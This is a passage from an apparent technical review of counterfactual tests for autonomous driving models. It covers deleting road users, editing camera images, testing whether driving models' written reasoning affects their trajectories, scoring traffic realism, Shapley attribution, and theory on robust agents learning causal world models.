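Simulation also let them measure a neighbour's true effect, by rerunning the scene without that neighbour and measuring how far the main pedestrian's path moved. A neighbour with a large effect was a direct cause if the main pedestrian could see it at some point, and an indirect cause otherwise. They then measured how far the forecasts of six models moved when the same neighbour was removed. If removing a neighbour moves the simulated path by 1.0 m but a model's forecast by only 0.4 m, the model's error is 0.6 m.

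The six models' average errors ranged from 0.024 to 0.049 for neighbours with no real effect, from 0.330 to 0.723 for direct causes, and from 0.354 to 0.724 for indirect causes. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that recent models are already partly robust to the deletion of irrelevant neighbours, and that their main weakness is underestimating real influence, especially indirect influence.

A low error for irrelevant neighbours can come from insensitivity as well as from understanding, because a model that ignored everybody would have no error for them. The evidence that models underestimate effects is better, because Rahimi and colleagues plotted the strongest model's estimates against the true effects, and most were too low. All six models had a larger error for indirect causes than for direct ones, though in one the difference was only 0.001.

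The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to, because Roelofs and colleagues also found much smaller changes when they deleted only a few non-causal road users. But the reply used simulated pedestrians, who have no lanes or traffic lights and respond only to people they can see, so its results don't show how well models forecast cars in a queue.

### What deleting one road user can miss

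If two pedestrians block the road, deleting either one leaves the other in the way. The car still stops, so deleting them one at a time makes it look as if neither had any effect. Roelofs and colleagues give this as a reason to rely on human labels instead.

*Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) describes the reverse test, which adds one object to an empty road and measures how far the planned path moves. Each of the two pedestrians would then have a clear effect. However, this test can miss road users that matter only in combination. A car in the left lane may have no effect on an empty road but matter a great deal when the ego vehicle is planning to overtake a lorry.

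A deletion test also measures only an object's current effect on the plan. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao et al., 2026), a set of test questions about driving scenes, divides visible objects into three groups. An active object is affecting the ego vehicle now. A dormant object, such as a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, isn't affecting it yet but could within half a second. A distractor has no plausible way of affecting it. Deleting the waiting pedestrian may leave the plan unchanged, just as deleting a parked car across the street would. An unchanged plan therefore doesn't mean that the model would ignore the pedestrian if they stepped out.

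### Removing objects from camera images

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and outputs a trajectory, and it may also write out its reasoning. Removing a car from its input is harder than deleting one from a list of objects, because the car has to be edited out of the images and the gap filled in.

Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, did this for Alpamayo 1, a model from Nvidia. They chose 210 scenes from nuScenes and, from each, took the front-camera image with the most visible objects. A program outlined the objects, and an image generator replaced them one at a time with plausible background, producing 3,062 pairs of original and edited images.

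Alpamayo 1 chooses its trajectories partly at random. Panda and colleagues therefore drew several trajectories for each image and averaged them. If p̄ₜ is the average position at step t and T the number of steps, the average deviation caused by removing an object is

AD = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖p̄ₜ(edited) − p̄ₜ(original)‖

The final deviation, FD, is the same distance measured only at the last step. Averaging the trajectories can hide an obstacle's effect. If half of them pass the obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average runs straight through it. If removing the obstacle made them all go straight, AD would be zero.

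The results by object type are mostly reasonable. Removing a bus moved the trajectory by an average of 0.66 m, a truck by 0.51 m, a traffic light by 0.48 m, a person by 0.46 m and a car by 0.35 m. Traffic lights had a large effect for their size. Where the colour was clear, removing a red light moved the trajectory by 0.76 m and a green one by 0.23 m, but this comparison covers only 119 of the 531 lights.

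The results for individual objects are much less reliable. Panda and colleagues ran everything three times with different random seeds and ranked the objects in each scene by AD. Only 39.7% of the objects in the top three stayed there, and 14.6% kept their exact rank. This is better than chance, since a scene had about 15 objects and a random ranking would keep about 20% of the top three in a second run. But a single run still can't reliably identify the three most important objects in a scene.

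In one scene, a tennis racket ranked first. It was the only racket in the collection, and the automatic detector that labeled it may have mistaken something else for a racket. A rank also doesn't measure the size of an effect, because some object has to come first even in a scene where none has much effect. Cases with ordinary objects are more worrying. For example, a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one who was stepping into the ego vehicle's path.

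The set-up may have caused some of these errors. Alpamayo 1 received a single still image from the front camera, and Panda and colleagues set the input from all the other cameras to zero. A still image contains no motion, so it's hard to tell from one whether a pedestrian at the edge of the road is stepping onto the road or off it. The same model might rank the two pedestrians correctly with video. Blank images from the other cameras are also an unusual input and may make the output less stable.

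The image-editing test also lacks a measure of noise, so it can't show which of the smaller deviations are responses to an object. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez first measured how much PlanT's output varied when nothing relevant had changed, and counted only larger effects. A similar baseline here could come from running the unedited image repeatedly with different seeds, or from repainting an empty stretch of pavement.

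Panda and colleagues also report that 49.3% of the removals brought the best trajectory closer to the human driver's. They take this as a sign that the model does not simply track the most safety-critical road user. The figure is weak evidence for that, because small random shifts would also bring the trajectory closer about half the time. The study is good evidence that large vehicles and red lights affect Alpamayo 1, but poor evidence about which object caused a particular plan.

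### Does the written reasoning affect the trajectory?

Many vision-language-action models generate a written reason before they output a trajectory, which seems to offer an easier way to find out what influenced their driving. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that text affects the driving.

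The study covered four models. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then its actions in one continuous sequence. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 share a design in which the model writes a single sentence and a separate component produces the trajectory, but Alpamayo-1.5 had additional training by reinforcement learning. ORION answers a series of questions about the scene, then passes its planner a numerical summary instead of the text.

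For each scene, Manalu and colleagues kept the images the same, changed the model's own text, and had it produce a new trajectory. They made five kinds of change:

- delete the text
- replace it with meaningless filler of the same length
- swap in the decision from another scene
- have a language model rewrite the decision so that it is wrong, for example "left" instead of "right"
- negate the decision with a fixed template, for example by stating that the path is clear and there is no need to stop.

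A trajectory might shift after any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. To allow for this, they also gave each model a paraphrase of its original text and subtracted the shift that this caused:

effect of an edit = shift after the edit − shift after the paraphrase

Suppose the original text is "Stop to yield to the pedestrian". Paraphrasing it moves the trajectory by 0.3 m, and replacing it with a statement that the road is clear moves the trajectory by 0.5 m. Only 0.2 m of the second shift can be due to the change in meaning, but without the paraphrase as a control, we would attribute all 0.5 m to it.

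For comparison, they also blanked the cameras, which shifted the trajectories by 2.4 to 3.3 m on average. The table shows each edit's average effect as a percentage of that shift, calculated from their results. AutoVLA appears twice because they tested it on two datasets, DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV.

| Model and recordings | Deleted | Filler | Swapped | Wrong decision | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
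| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 10.1% | 1.4% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | −0.7% | 4.4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 18.3% |

AutoVLA and ORION depended more on having some normal text than on what the text said. Telling ORION to do the wrong thing had no more effect than paraphrasing the text. In Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, all three changes of meaning had a clear effect, and deleting the text had almost none. The extra reinforcement learning may have strengthened the link between text and trajectory, although one pair of models is weak evidence.

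*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites a similar contrast from VLADriveBench, a separate test in the CARLA simulator. Changing Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning affected its actions, while ORION's reasoning accompanied its actions without influencing them.

However, the text's effect is "weak" relative to that of blanking the cameras, which removes nearly everything a model has to go on, so even an important sentence could look minor by comparison. For Alpamayo-1.5, a wrong decision in the text moved the end of the trajectory by 2.1 m more than a paraphrase did, which on a narrow road could be enough to make the car hit a parked truck instead of passing it.

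A weak response to false text can also be good driving. If the text describes the road as clear but the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should stop. But the car then stops because of the camera images, so the text can't be treated as the step that produced the decision.

### When the named object disappears

Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images, removing the object given as the reason in a model's output, such as a stopped truck, from every view in which it appeared. The model then generated new reasoning and a new trajectory. They prepared edited images covering 157 such objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

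The new text never described the removed object as present or relevant, which is encouraging because it means the models' descriptions depend on what is in the images.

The trajectory did not always change to match the new text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 generated text giving a stopped truck as the reason to move right. Without the truck, the text gave another vehicle as the reason to move left, but the trajectory stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues checked the cases by eye and did not report how often this happened or how far the trajectories moved.

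AutoVLA's unedited text agreed with its trajectory about left and right in 187 of 202 cases on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. The two agreed in only 71 of 155 cases for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, about as often as expected by chance.

This count may make the Alpamayo models look less consistent than they are, because it compares the stated direction with the side on which the trajectory ends. A car that moves slightly left around an obstacle, as stated, will still end up on the right if the road bends right. Such small movements are common in the examples of Alpamayo's text, whereas AutoVLA's left and right trajectories ended a median of 7 m apart on DriveLM, which suggests proper turns.

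AutoVLA's text usually matched its direction, but changing the decision in the text had little effect, so a match between the two does not show that the text influences the driving. Both probably depend on the same inputs, such as the images and the driving instruction. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, notes that some designs produce the text and the trajectory from shared visual features without making the trajectory depend on the text.

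### What "I slow for the pedestrian" would have to mean

Suppose a driving model writes "I slow for the pedestrian" and the car slows down. The sentence may be true because the pedestrian's presence makes the car slow, which researchers can test by removing the pedestrian from the images and checking whether the planned speed rises. The sentence may also be part of how the model reached its decision. To test that, researchers can keep the images the same and compare the planned speed after changing the sentence's meaning with the planned speed after paraphrasing it.

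If removing the pedestrian raises the speed but changing the sentence does nothing, the car is slowing for the pedestrian. The sentence is correct but doesn't affect the driving, like the dashboard light in de Haan and colleagues' example. If changing the sentence changes the speed but removing the pedestrian doesn't, the sentence affects the driving but gives the wrong reason. The car may be slowing for a red light behind the pedestrian.

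When a model's text and trajectory are weakly coupled, it could give a different reason and drive in much the same way. The stated reason may still be true, but it isn't sufficient evidence by itself. An investigator who wants to know why a car failed to slow down would learn more by deleting the pedestrian from the scene and rerunning the model. CEMA's explanations have an advantage because they come from rerunning the planner rather than from text the planner generates about itself.

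Correct answers about a scene can't replace this test either. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models causal questions, such as whether the ego vehicle would still have gone if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than guessing. They also compared the models' trajectories with reference trajectories for changed scenes. Models that answered well were not reliably better at adjusting their trajectories.

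Training can somewhat strengthen the link between a model's stated reasoning and its decisions. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Gammelli and Pavone (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful, for instance if learning to write about pedestrians makes a model better at detecting them. Their training method scored 4% higher on a measure of faithfulness than the best existing method for aligning text with actions, and 18% higher than training that only reduced trajectory error, while the driving stayed about as good.

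## When can a counterfactual result about traffic be trusted?

Deleting a pedestrian from a scene and rerunning a driving model shows whether the pedestrian affected that run. The result is weak evidence about real traffic if the other drivers in the changed scene behave in ways no real driver would, or if the scene could never occur.

### Would real drivers have reacted that way?

Suppose a policy brakes for a plastic bag, and a tester wants to know whether the car behind would hit it. In log replay, the car behind would follow its recorded path and hit the braking car. In IDM traffic, it would brake with no reaction time and probably stop. A real driver's response would fall somewhere between these two, so the tester's judgment of the policy depends on which traffic model they chose.

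*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) also describes replayed drivers as too aggressive and rule-based ones, such as IDM, as too accommodating. In a merging test, IDM may instead be too aggressive because, as Hagedorn and colleagues point out, it can't react to a car in an adjacent lane.

In nuPlan's reactive mode, pedestrians and cyclists do not react to the policy being tested. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes nuPlan, explains that this is because their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model. If a policy drives slowly onto a crossing, the other cars respond but the pedestrians do not.

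Learned traffic models come closer to recorded traffic than IDM does. Peng and colleagues compared the distributions of times to collision in simulations and recordings. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, IDM traffic scored 0.0615 and their own learned traffic scored 0.0149. Their traffic includes cars that repeat the recording, which improves its score. But Nexus, the diffusion model they built on, also did much better than IDM, scoring 0.018.

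### How the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge scores realism

The best-known measure of realism in learned traffic comes from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC). A traffic model receives a map and 1.1 seconds of a recorded scene, then simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. The score measures how probable the recorded behaviour is, as estimated from those simulations.

It covers nine quantities. Four describe a road user's motion (speed, acceleration and the two equivalents for turning), three its interactions (distance to the nearest object, time to collision and collisions), and two its position (distance to the road edge and leaving the road). For each quantity, the simulated values form a histogram. If pₜ is the share of simulated values in the same bin as the recorded value at time t, and T is the number of time steps, the score for that quantity is

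m = exp[(1/T) · Σ log pₜ]

If half of a car's simulated speeds are between 8 and 10 m/s, a quarter are between 10 and 12 m/s, and the real car spent four seconds in each range, its speed score is √(0.5 × 0.25), or about 0.35. The overall score is a weighted average of all nine scores, with collisions and leaving the road counted double.

Even exact copies of the recording score less than 1, because the histogram combines all the time steps. Copies of the car in the example would have half their speeds in each range and score 0.5. In 2023, exact copies of the recordings scored 0.722 overall, the best entry scored 0.645, and cars that kept a constant velocity scored 0.287.

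Waymo has since changed the formula, so scores from different years are not comparable. The 2025 version includes traffic-light violations. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports scores on that version of 0.3985 for constant velocity and 0.6988 for a learned model called TrafficBots V1.5.

One model can be more realistic than another and still drive less safely. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a version of SMART had the highest realism score, 0.755, but collided more often and completed fewer drives than self-play policies that scored lower on realism.

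A more serious limitation of WOSAC for counterfactual tests is that the traffic model also drives the ego vehicle. If the model predicts that the ego vehicle will go through a junction, it can drive it through and let the car behind follow. In a real test, the policy controls the ego vehicle and may stop it. Distelzweig and colleagues also had one policy drive every vehicle when they measured realism. Montali and colleagues themselves suggested testing traffic models around an ego policy that the entrants don't control.

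### When the traffic model does not drive the ego vehicle

Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Simulation*, ran a test of this kind on 4,393 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They simulated each scene in two ways, first with the traffic model controlling everyone, then with the ego vehicle repeating its recorded movements while the model controlled the rest. Because the ego vehicle's movements in the second simulation are the real ones, the recording shows how the other drivers responded to them.

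If M is the realism score with full control and M̂ the score with a replayed ego vehicle, the change is

ΔM = M − M̂

If a scene scores 0.70 with full control and 0.62 with the replayed ego vehicle, the change of 0.08 means that the traffic became less realistic. The replayed ego vehicle raises M̂ because it matches the recording perfectly, and this can hide a problem elsewhere. Schofield and colleagues therefore also calculated the change without the ego vehicle. They counted the simulation as confused if either change was greater than 0.05.

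In one scene, TrafficBots V1.5 predicted that the ego vehicle would drive through a junction without slowing down. But the replayed ego vehicle stopped when the light turned yellow, and the simulated car behind ran into it.

| Traffic model | Realism with full control | Average change, ego vehicle excluded | Confused scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 0.025 | 16.7% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 0.038 | 35.6% |
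| SMART | 0.746 | 0.001 | 0.6% |
| TrafficBots V1.5 with control dropout | 0.655 | 0.007 | 7.2% |

GUMP was more realistic than TrafficBots but was confused roughly twice as often. Schofield and colleagues attribute SMART's stability to its training on recorded situations. GUMP and TrafficBots trained in simulations where they controlled every road user, so they never encountered a vehicle that departed from their predictions.

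One of SMART's results contains an error or an unexplained change of method. The reported average change with the ego vehicle included is −0.003, but the published formula averages absolute values, which can't be negative. If −0.003 is an ordinary average, increases and decreases may have cancelled out. The 0.6% figure is better evidence because it comes from counting individual scenes.

The last row shows a remedy called control dropout. During training, each road user has a 10% chance of following its recording instead of the model's prediction, so the model trains alongside vehicles it doesn't control. This cut the share of confused scenes by more than half, with little loss of realism. But the uncontrolled vehicles followed recordings in both training and testing, so the result doesn't show how the model would perform with a policy that drives differently.

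Schofield and colleagues also changed which road users count towards the score. WOSAC scores only some road users and may leave out ones that affect the ego vehicle. When they instead scored the road users that the CausalAgents labels identify as affecting it, the average change for TrafficBots was 0.042, 68% more than for the standard selection. Scoring both groups raised the share of confused scenes from 16.7% to 24.8%.

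The choice matters because an unrealistic car three streets away has no effect on the policy, while a car behind the ego vehicle that fails to brake can make a correct stop look like a mistake. A policy trained in such traffic might learn not to stop at yellow lights. The labels are an imperfect guide, though. They mark road users that influence the ego vehicle, and Schofield and colleagues assume that influence usually goes both ways. The car behind at the yellow light depends on the ego vehicle, but a labeller could reasonably decide that it doesn't influence the ego vehicle.

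### When the ego vehicle does something new

A policy under test often does something the recorded driver did not. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, built 2,636 nuPlan scenes in which the ego vehicle turns a different way, takes a different position on the road or changes its timing. They chose these paths so that other drivers would have to react. When the other cars simply followed their recorded paths, at least one collided with the ego vehicle in 83.46% of scenes.

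The main measure is the average number of vehicles per scene that hit the ego vehicle and are at fault. It was 0.98 in log replay and 0.14 with the learned model SMART, so learned traffic does react. CTG, the weakest of the six learned models, had 0.62.

SMART's figure was only 0.0125, about a tenth as high, when it also drove the ego vehicle. SMART therefore works well with an ego vehicle it doesn't control, as Schofield and colleagues found, but probably only while that vehicle drives much as the human did. CATK, a version of SMART with further training, had a better realism score but hit the ego vehicle just as often.

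No recording shows how the real drivers would have responded to the new paths, so Zhang and colleagues could not measure realism here. They instead checked for collisions, driving off the road or in the wrong direction, and impossible acceleration or steering. Traffic that gently stopped whenever the ego vehicle came near could pass all these checks without resembling real traffic.

Repeating a test with several traffic models can help show whether a failure depends on the choice of model. If a policy hits a merging car in log replay, IDM traffic and learned traffic, the failure probably doesn't depend on that choice. If the collision happens only in log replay, the more likely cause is that the replayed car doesn't brake in response to the policy.

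The other drivers should also keep their original intentions. Suppose a tester makes the ego vehicle brake, and a car that left the motorway in the recording now stays on it and crashes. If the traffic model picked a new destination for that car at random, the braking may have had nothing to do with the crash. *MixSim* (2023) avoids this by inferring each driver's route from the recording, then letting the driver react to the changed traffic along that route. Inferring the route corresponds to abduction, the first step in Pearl's procedure.

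### Could the changed scene occur?

A policy may respond to how unusual a scene is rather than to the intended change. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by requiring the ego vehicle's new path to be physically possible and to stay within the drivable area. They also required that the other drivers could reasonably avoid the conflict, and they checked the selected paths by hand.

Deletion tests raise the same problem. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (2021) discusses what should replace a deleted road user. Common methods insert a random example from the data or a fixed default value. A random car from another scene might drive through a wall or overlap with a parked van, so the paper removes neighbouring road users without replacing them.

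Even when a tester removes a road user completely, the ego vehicle's recent motion can still reflect that road user's influence. Suppose the ego vehicle has slowed to 4 m/s behind a cyclist, and the tester deletes the cyclist. The ego vehicle's recent positions still show it slowing down. If the policy continues at 4 m/s, it may be repeating its own recent motion, as in the copycat problem, and the test would wrongly suggest that the cyclist had no effect. Starting the changed simulation before the ego vehicle reached the cyclist would avoid this.

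### Two cars that are each enough

Some results are misleading even when the scene is perfectly realistic. Suppose two cars have stopped across the ego vehicle's lane at the same distance, and the policy brakes at 3 m/s² if at least one is there. Deleting either car alone doesn't change the braking, so a test that deletes one car at a time measures an effect of zero for each.

The Shapley value, from game theory, deals with this by averaging each car's effect over every order in which the cars can be added to an empty scene. If the first car is added first, braking rises from 0 to 3 m/s², and adding the second changes nothing. In the other order, the second car raises braking by 3 m/s² and the first changes nothing. Each car's average is (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 m/s².

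For n road users, let v(S) be the braking when only the group S is present. The Shapley value of road user i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every group S without i, and |S| is the number of road users in it. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this is the only rule with four properties:

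- The shares add up to the total effect.
- Road users with identical effects get equal shares.
- A road user that never changes the outcome gets zero.
- If two outcomes are added together, so are the shares.

The 1.5 is a fair share of the braking in this sense. It doesn't mean that the policy would brake 1.5 m/s² less without one of the cars, and no combination of cars makes it brake at 1.5 m/s². Two other policies would give the same value:

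| Policy | No cars | One car | Both cars | Effect of deleting one of two | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either car is enough | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Each car adds to the braking | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Brakes only for both | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

The last row could describe a policy that drives around one blocked lane but has to stop when both are blocked. The Shapley value can't distinguish these policies, so with two or three important road users, it is better to report the braking for every combination of them.

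Evaluating every group of road users soon becomes impossible as their number grows. Twenty of them form 2²⁰ groups, or just over a million. *MACIE* (2025), which uses Shapley values to explain the behaviour of groups of agents, therefore estimates these values from a random sample of groups. But sampling doesn't make the scenes more plausible. The Shapley formula gives groups of every size the same total weight, so nearly empty versions of a busy junction count as much as nearly complete ones.

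*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to models that forecast a road user's path. The resulting values measure how much each neighbour improves or worsens the forecast, so they can't be read as effects on braking. For one model, QEANet, the average error was 1.116 m without any neighbours, 1.053 m with all of them and 0.961 m with only the helpful ones. The last figure is optimistic because identifying the helpful neighbours required knowing the correct path.

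QEANet was also trained five times with different random seeds. Each trained copy gave consistent results across repeated runs, but the neighbours that helped differed between copies almost as much as if they had been picked at random. A Shapley value that is accurate for one trained network can therefore be wrong for another with the same design and training data.

### A large response can be wrong

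All these numbers measure sensitivity, or how strongly the policy responds. Judging whether a response is correct also requires a norm, meaning a standard for how the policy ought to respond. For example, a policy that swerves away from a parked car on the far side of the street responds strongly but wrongly, while easing off slightly for a cyclist 80 m ahead may be exactly right.

Researchers could check a counterfactual result against human labels of which road users matter. Jost and colleagues object that such labels are subjective and too expensive to produce for large datasets. The labels also don't specify how the policy should respond, so a policy that accelerates towards a labelled pedestrian would pass a test of whether it responds to the right people.

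The labels can also lead to different conclusions depending on what is measured. Jost and colleagues conclude that the forecasting model MTR doesn't prioritise the relevant road users, because those labelled as causal were only slightly more likely than chance to improve its forecasts. But deleting the causal road users changed MTR's error by 61.7%, compared with 12.7% for the non-causal ones. MTR evidently does respond more to the road users that people consider relevant, even if this doesn't reliably improve its forecasts.

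Traffic rules are more specific, but they leave much of driving open, such as whether to let someone merge. Drivers sometimes have to break a rule, for example by crossing a solid line to get past a broken-down lorry. nuPlan's score, which Wang and colleagues describe as mostly a set of thresholds and constraint checks, has a related weakness in that it depends on how the other traffic is simulated. The same recorded human path scored much higher in Peng and colleagues' learned traffic than in IDM traffic.

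Collisions are an obvious sign of failure, but a policy can avoid them by luck or by never moving, as Montali and colleagues point out. A collision can also be someone else's fault, so Zhang and colleagues had to decide fault from the vehicles' positions and headings, which introduces a rule about who should have given way.

The remaining candidate is similarity to human driving, which WOSAC measures. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) found that this measure can penalise safer driving. The 2024 scoring gave misleading results of this kind in about 6% of the scenes reviewed, especially on whether vehicles left the road. People also make mistakes that a policy shouldn't copy.

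Since each norm has gaps, a tester can write down the required response before running the test. If a pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead, the tester might require the tested car to stop before the crossing. If a car is parked behind a wall, the tester might require that deleting the parked car change the planned speed by less than 0.2 m/s. These limits are still judgements, but other people can examine them, and the tester can't adjust them afterwards to fit the result.

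### What a finite set of worlds can establish

A policy might pass when another car cuts in 10 m or 15 m ahead, but fail at 12 m because it hesitates between braking and changing lanes. Testing at 12 m would reveal this failure but leave other distances untested. Ruling out failures between the tests would require a guarantee that the outcome changes only gradually with distance, which is rarely available for policies that switch between going and waiting.

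The number of combinations is an even bigger obstacle. If ten other drivers can each choose one of five behaviours, there are 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, possible scenarios. Allowing drivers to change behaviour partway through, or road conditions to vary, adds more.

Random testing can still put an upper bound on the failure rate. If a policy passes in all of 3,000 worlds drawn independently at random, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 0.1% of the worlds the same procedure would produce. For a fleet that meets 1,000 such situations a day, that could still mean almost one failure daily. The bound doesn't cover behaviour that the procedure never generates. Montali and colleagues note that the Waymo Open Motion Dataset has few examples of rare events such as collisions, so a model trained on it may seldom produce a badly distracted driver.

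Testing a policy in more worlds makes its failures easier to find. If it fails in 1% of worlds, 100 random tests have a 63% chance of revealing at least one failure, and 500 have a more than 99% chance. The worlds also need to vary. Ten thousand versions of a car braking ahead would not show how the policy responds when an oncoming driver turns across its path, but a few dozen tests of that turn might.

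## Does training on causal structure make driving policies generalise better?

Testing a policy in more worlds reveals its failures but does not correct them. One popular proposal is to build causal structure into training, so that a policy learns which road users affect which, rather than which events usually occur together. The main theoretical support comes from Richens and Everitt (2024). In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, they proved that an agent (any system that chooses actions to achieve something) that does well under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

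### What the theorem covers

The theorem concerns a single decision. The agent observes part of its environment, chooses an action D, and then receives a utility U that depends on D and the state of the environment. A causal Bayesian network describes the environment. This is a graph with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes.

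The changes are local interventions, which alter a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value. Setting a car's speed to 10 m/s is one example, and adding 2 m/s to it is another. Mixtures count too, such as applying one intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. After each change, the agent's regret is

δ = E[U with the best policy] − E[U with the agent's policy]

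If the regret is zero for every such mixture, the agent's choices are enough to work out the whole causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that affect the utility, directly or indirectly. If the regret is small but not zero, they give an approximate model that may lack some weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to δ.

The result requires some conditions:

- No single policy may be best in every version of the environment, since an agent could then do well without learning anything about it.
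- The action must not change any variable that in turn affects the utility. Richens and Everitt call such tasks unmediated.
- Every cause must be able to change the best action. A variable that alters only the spread of the outcomes, and not their average, leaves no trace in the agent's choices. Such finely balanced tasks are so rare that the theorem holds for "almost all" tasks in the mathematical sense.

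### How the proof recovers a model from choices

The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent switches from one action to another. In an invented example, the ego vehicle is waiting to cross a road while another car approaches a traffic light on that road. The other driver does not react to the ego vehicle. Crossing scores 1 if the other car stops and −4 if it continues, while waiting scores 0. We know these scores and want to infer from the agent's choices whether the light affects the other car.

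1. Force the light to red. The agent goes, so going has some positive average value v.
2. Find an intervention that reverses the choice. If we force the other car to continue, going is worth −4 and the agent waits.
3. Apply the first intervention with probability q and the second otherwise. The agent knows q but not which of the two happened. Raise q until the agent switches from waiting to going. At that point both actions are worth the same, so q·v − 4(1 − q) = 0.
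4. Solve for v. If the agent switches at q = 8/9, v is 0.5. Since v = p − 4(1 − p), where p is the probability that the other car stops, p is 0.9.
5. Force the light to green and repeat, this time mixing in an intervention that makes the other car stop. If p is now 0.1, the light affects the other car. If p is still 0.9, it does not.

An agent with a regret of up to 0.1 could switch at any q between 0.87 and 0.91. Our estimate of p would then fall between 0.88 and 0.92, so we can recover an approximately correct model from the behaviour of a nearly optimal agent.

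The AI Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains why the argument also applies to indirect causes. To control the utility despite changes, the agent has to account for the utility's direct causes, then for their causes, and so on.

The proof does not depend on the agent's internal structure. The agent has "learned" a causal model in the sense that someone could reconstruct one from its choices, but it may contain no causal module or anything that looks like a graph.

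### Other drivers react, so driving is mediated

The example works because the other driver does not react to the ego vehicle. The original theorem does not cover a merge, where the ego vehicle's action affects the utility through another driver's response. Forecasting from recordings is covered because a forecast changes nothing on the road, so the theorem applies to the forecasting models that Roelofs and colleagues tested, but not to a policy that controls a car.

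Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to tasks like driving, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) provides such an extension, which covers both environments with several agents and sequences of decisions in which the agent observes only part of the state.

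A shorter early version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, gives an algorithm that starts from the direct causes of the utility and works backwards, using switching points like those in the example. The algorithm assumes that the agent's policies are optimal, and it does not recover the probabilities of variables that the decision directly affects. If a model of merging has an arrow straight from the ego vehicle's action to the neighbour's braking, the algorithm does not recover how the neighbour reacts, which is what a driving policy most needs to know. Adding the ego vehicle's position as a variable between the two would help, because the unrecovered probabilities would then describe how the ego vehicle itself moves.

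For tasks with several agents, this version fixes the policies of all but one agent and treats them as part of the environment. It also assumes that we know what each of the other agents observes, but on a road nobody knows exactly where the other drivers are looking.

According to *General agents contain world models* (2025), an agent that can pursue many goals in one environment must have learned how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, though an agent that maximises only its immediate reward need not. These probabilities are not a full causal model because they don't determine which variables affect which. A policy that can drive to any address in one town might therefore predict the effects of its actions there well but still be unable to cope with drivers who behave differently.

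### Why a causal module is not enough

According to the theorem, robustness implies causal knowledge, but the converse does not follow. A policy with a module labelled "causal" may have learned the wrong causal graph, or the rest of the network may not use a correct one.

Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model makes it possible to find a good policy after a change, but the calculation requires knowing what has changed. A perfect model of how Boston drivers respond to a merging car gives wrong predictions in a city where drivers rarely make room, so the policy first has to find out that these drivers are different.

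The training data can be another obstacle. Richens and Everitt point out that no agent can learn a causal model that its data do not determine. In the earlier example with two lanes at a traffic light, a causal training objective could not reliably separate the influence of the light from that of the neighbouring car, because the recordings rarely show one changing without the other.

To judge whether causal training helped a driving system, we need to know what its designers mean by "causal", whether the test traffic was new to the system, and whether an equally large system without the causal part did worse.

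### CaAD: predicting the ego vehicle and its neighbours together

Many camera-based planners predict the ego vehicle's path separately from those of other road users, so the predictions may conflict. For example, the planned path might depend on another car making room when that car is predicted to speed up. *Causality-Aware End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Ego-Centric Joint Scene Modeling* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with CaAD, which extends the existing planner HiP-AD.

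During training, CaAD predicts several versions of the near future, each with a path for the ego vehicle and corresponding paths for other road users. A road user is relevant if one of its predicted paths would collide with the route the expert's car took. CaAD selects the version whose ego path is closest to the expert's and trains the relevant road users' paths in that version to match the recording. Irrelevant road users keep their separate predictions.

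Reinforcement learning then refines the ego vehicle's path. For each predicted future, CaAD samples a group of ego paths and gives each a reward r for safety, progress and comfort. How strongly training favours a path depends on

A = −1 if it causes a collision, and otherwise max(0, (r − mean of r) / standard deviation of r)

so a path gains probability only if it is better than the group's average.

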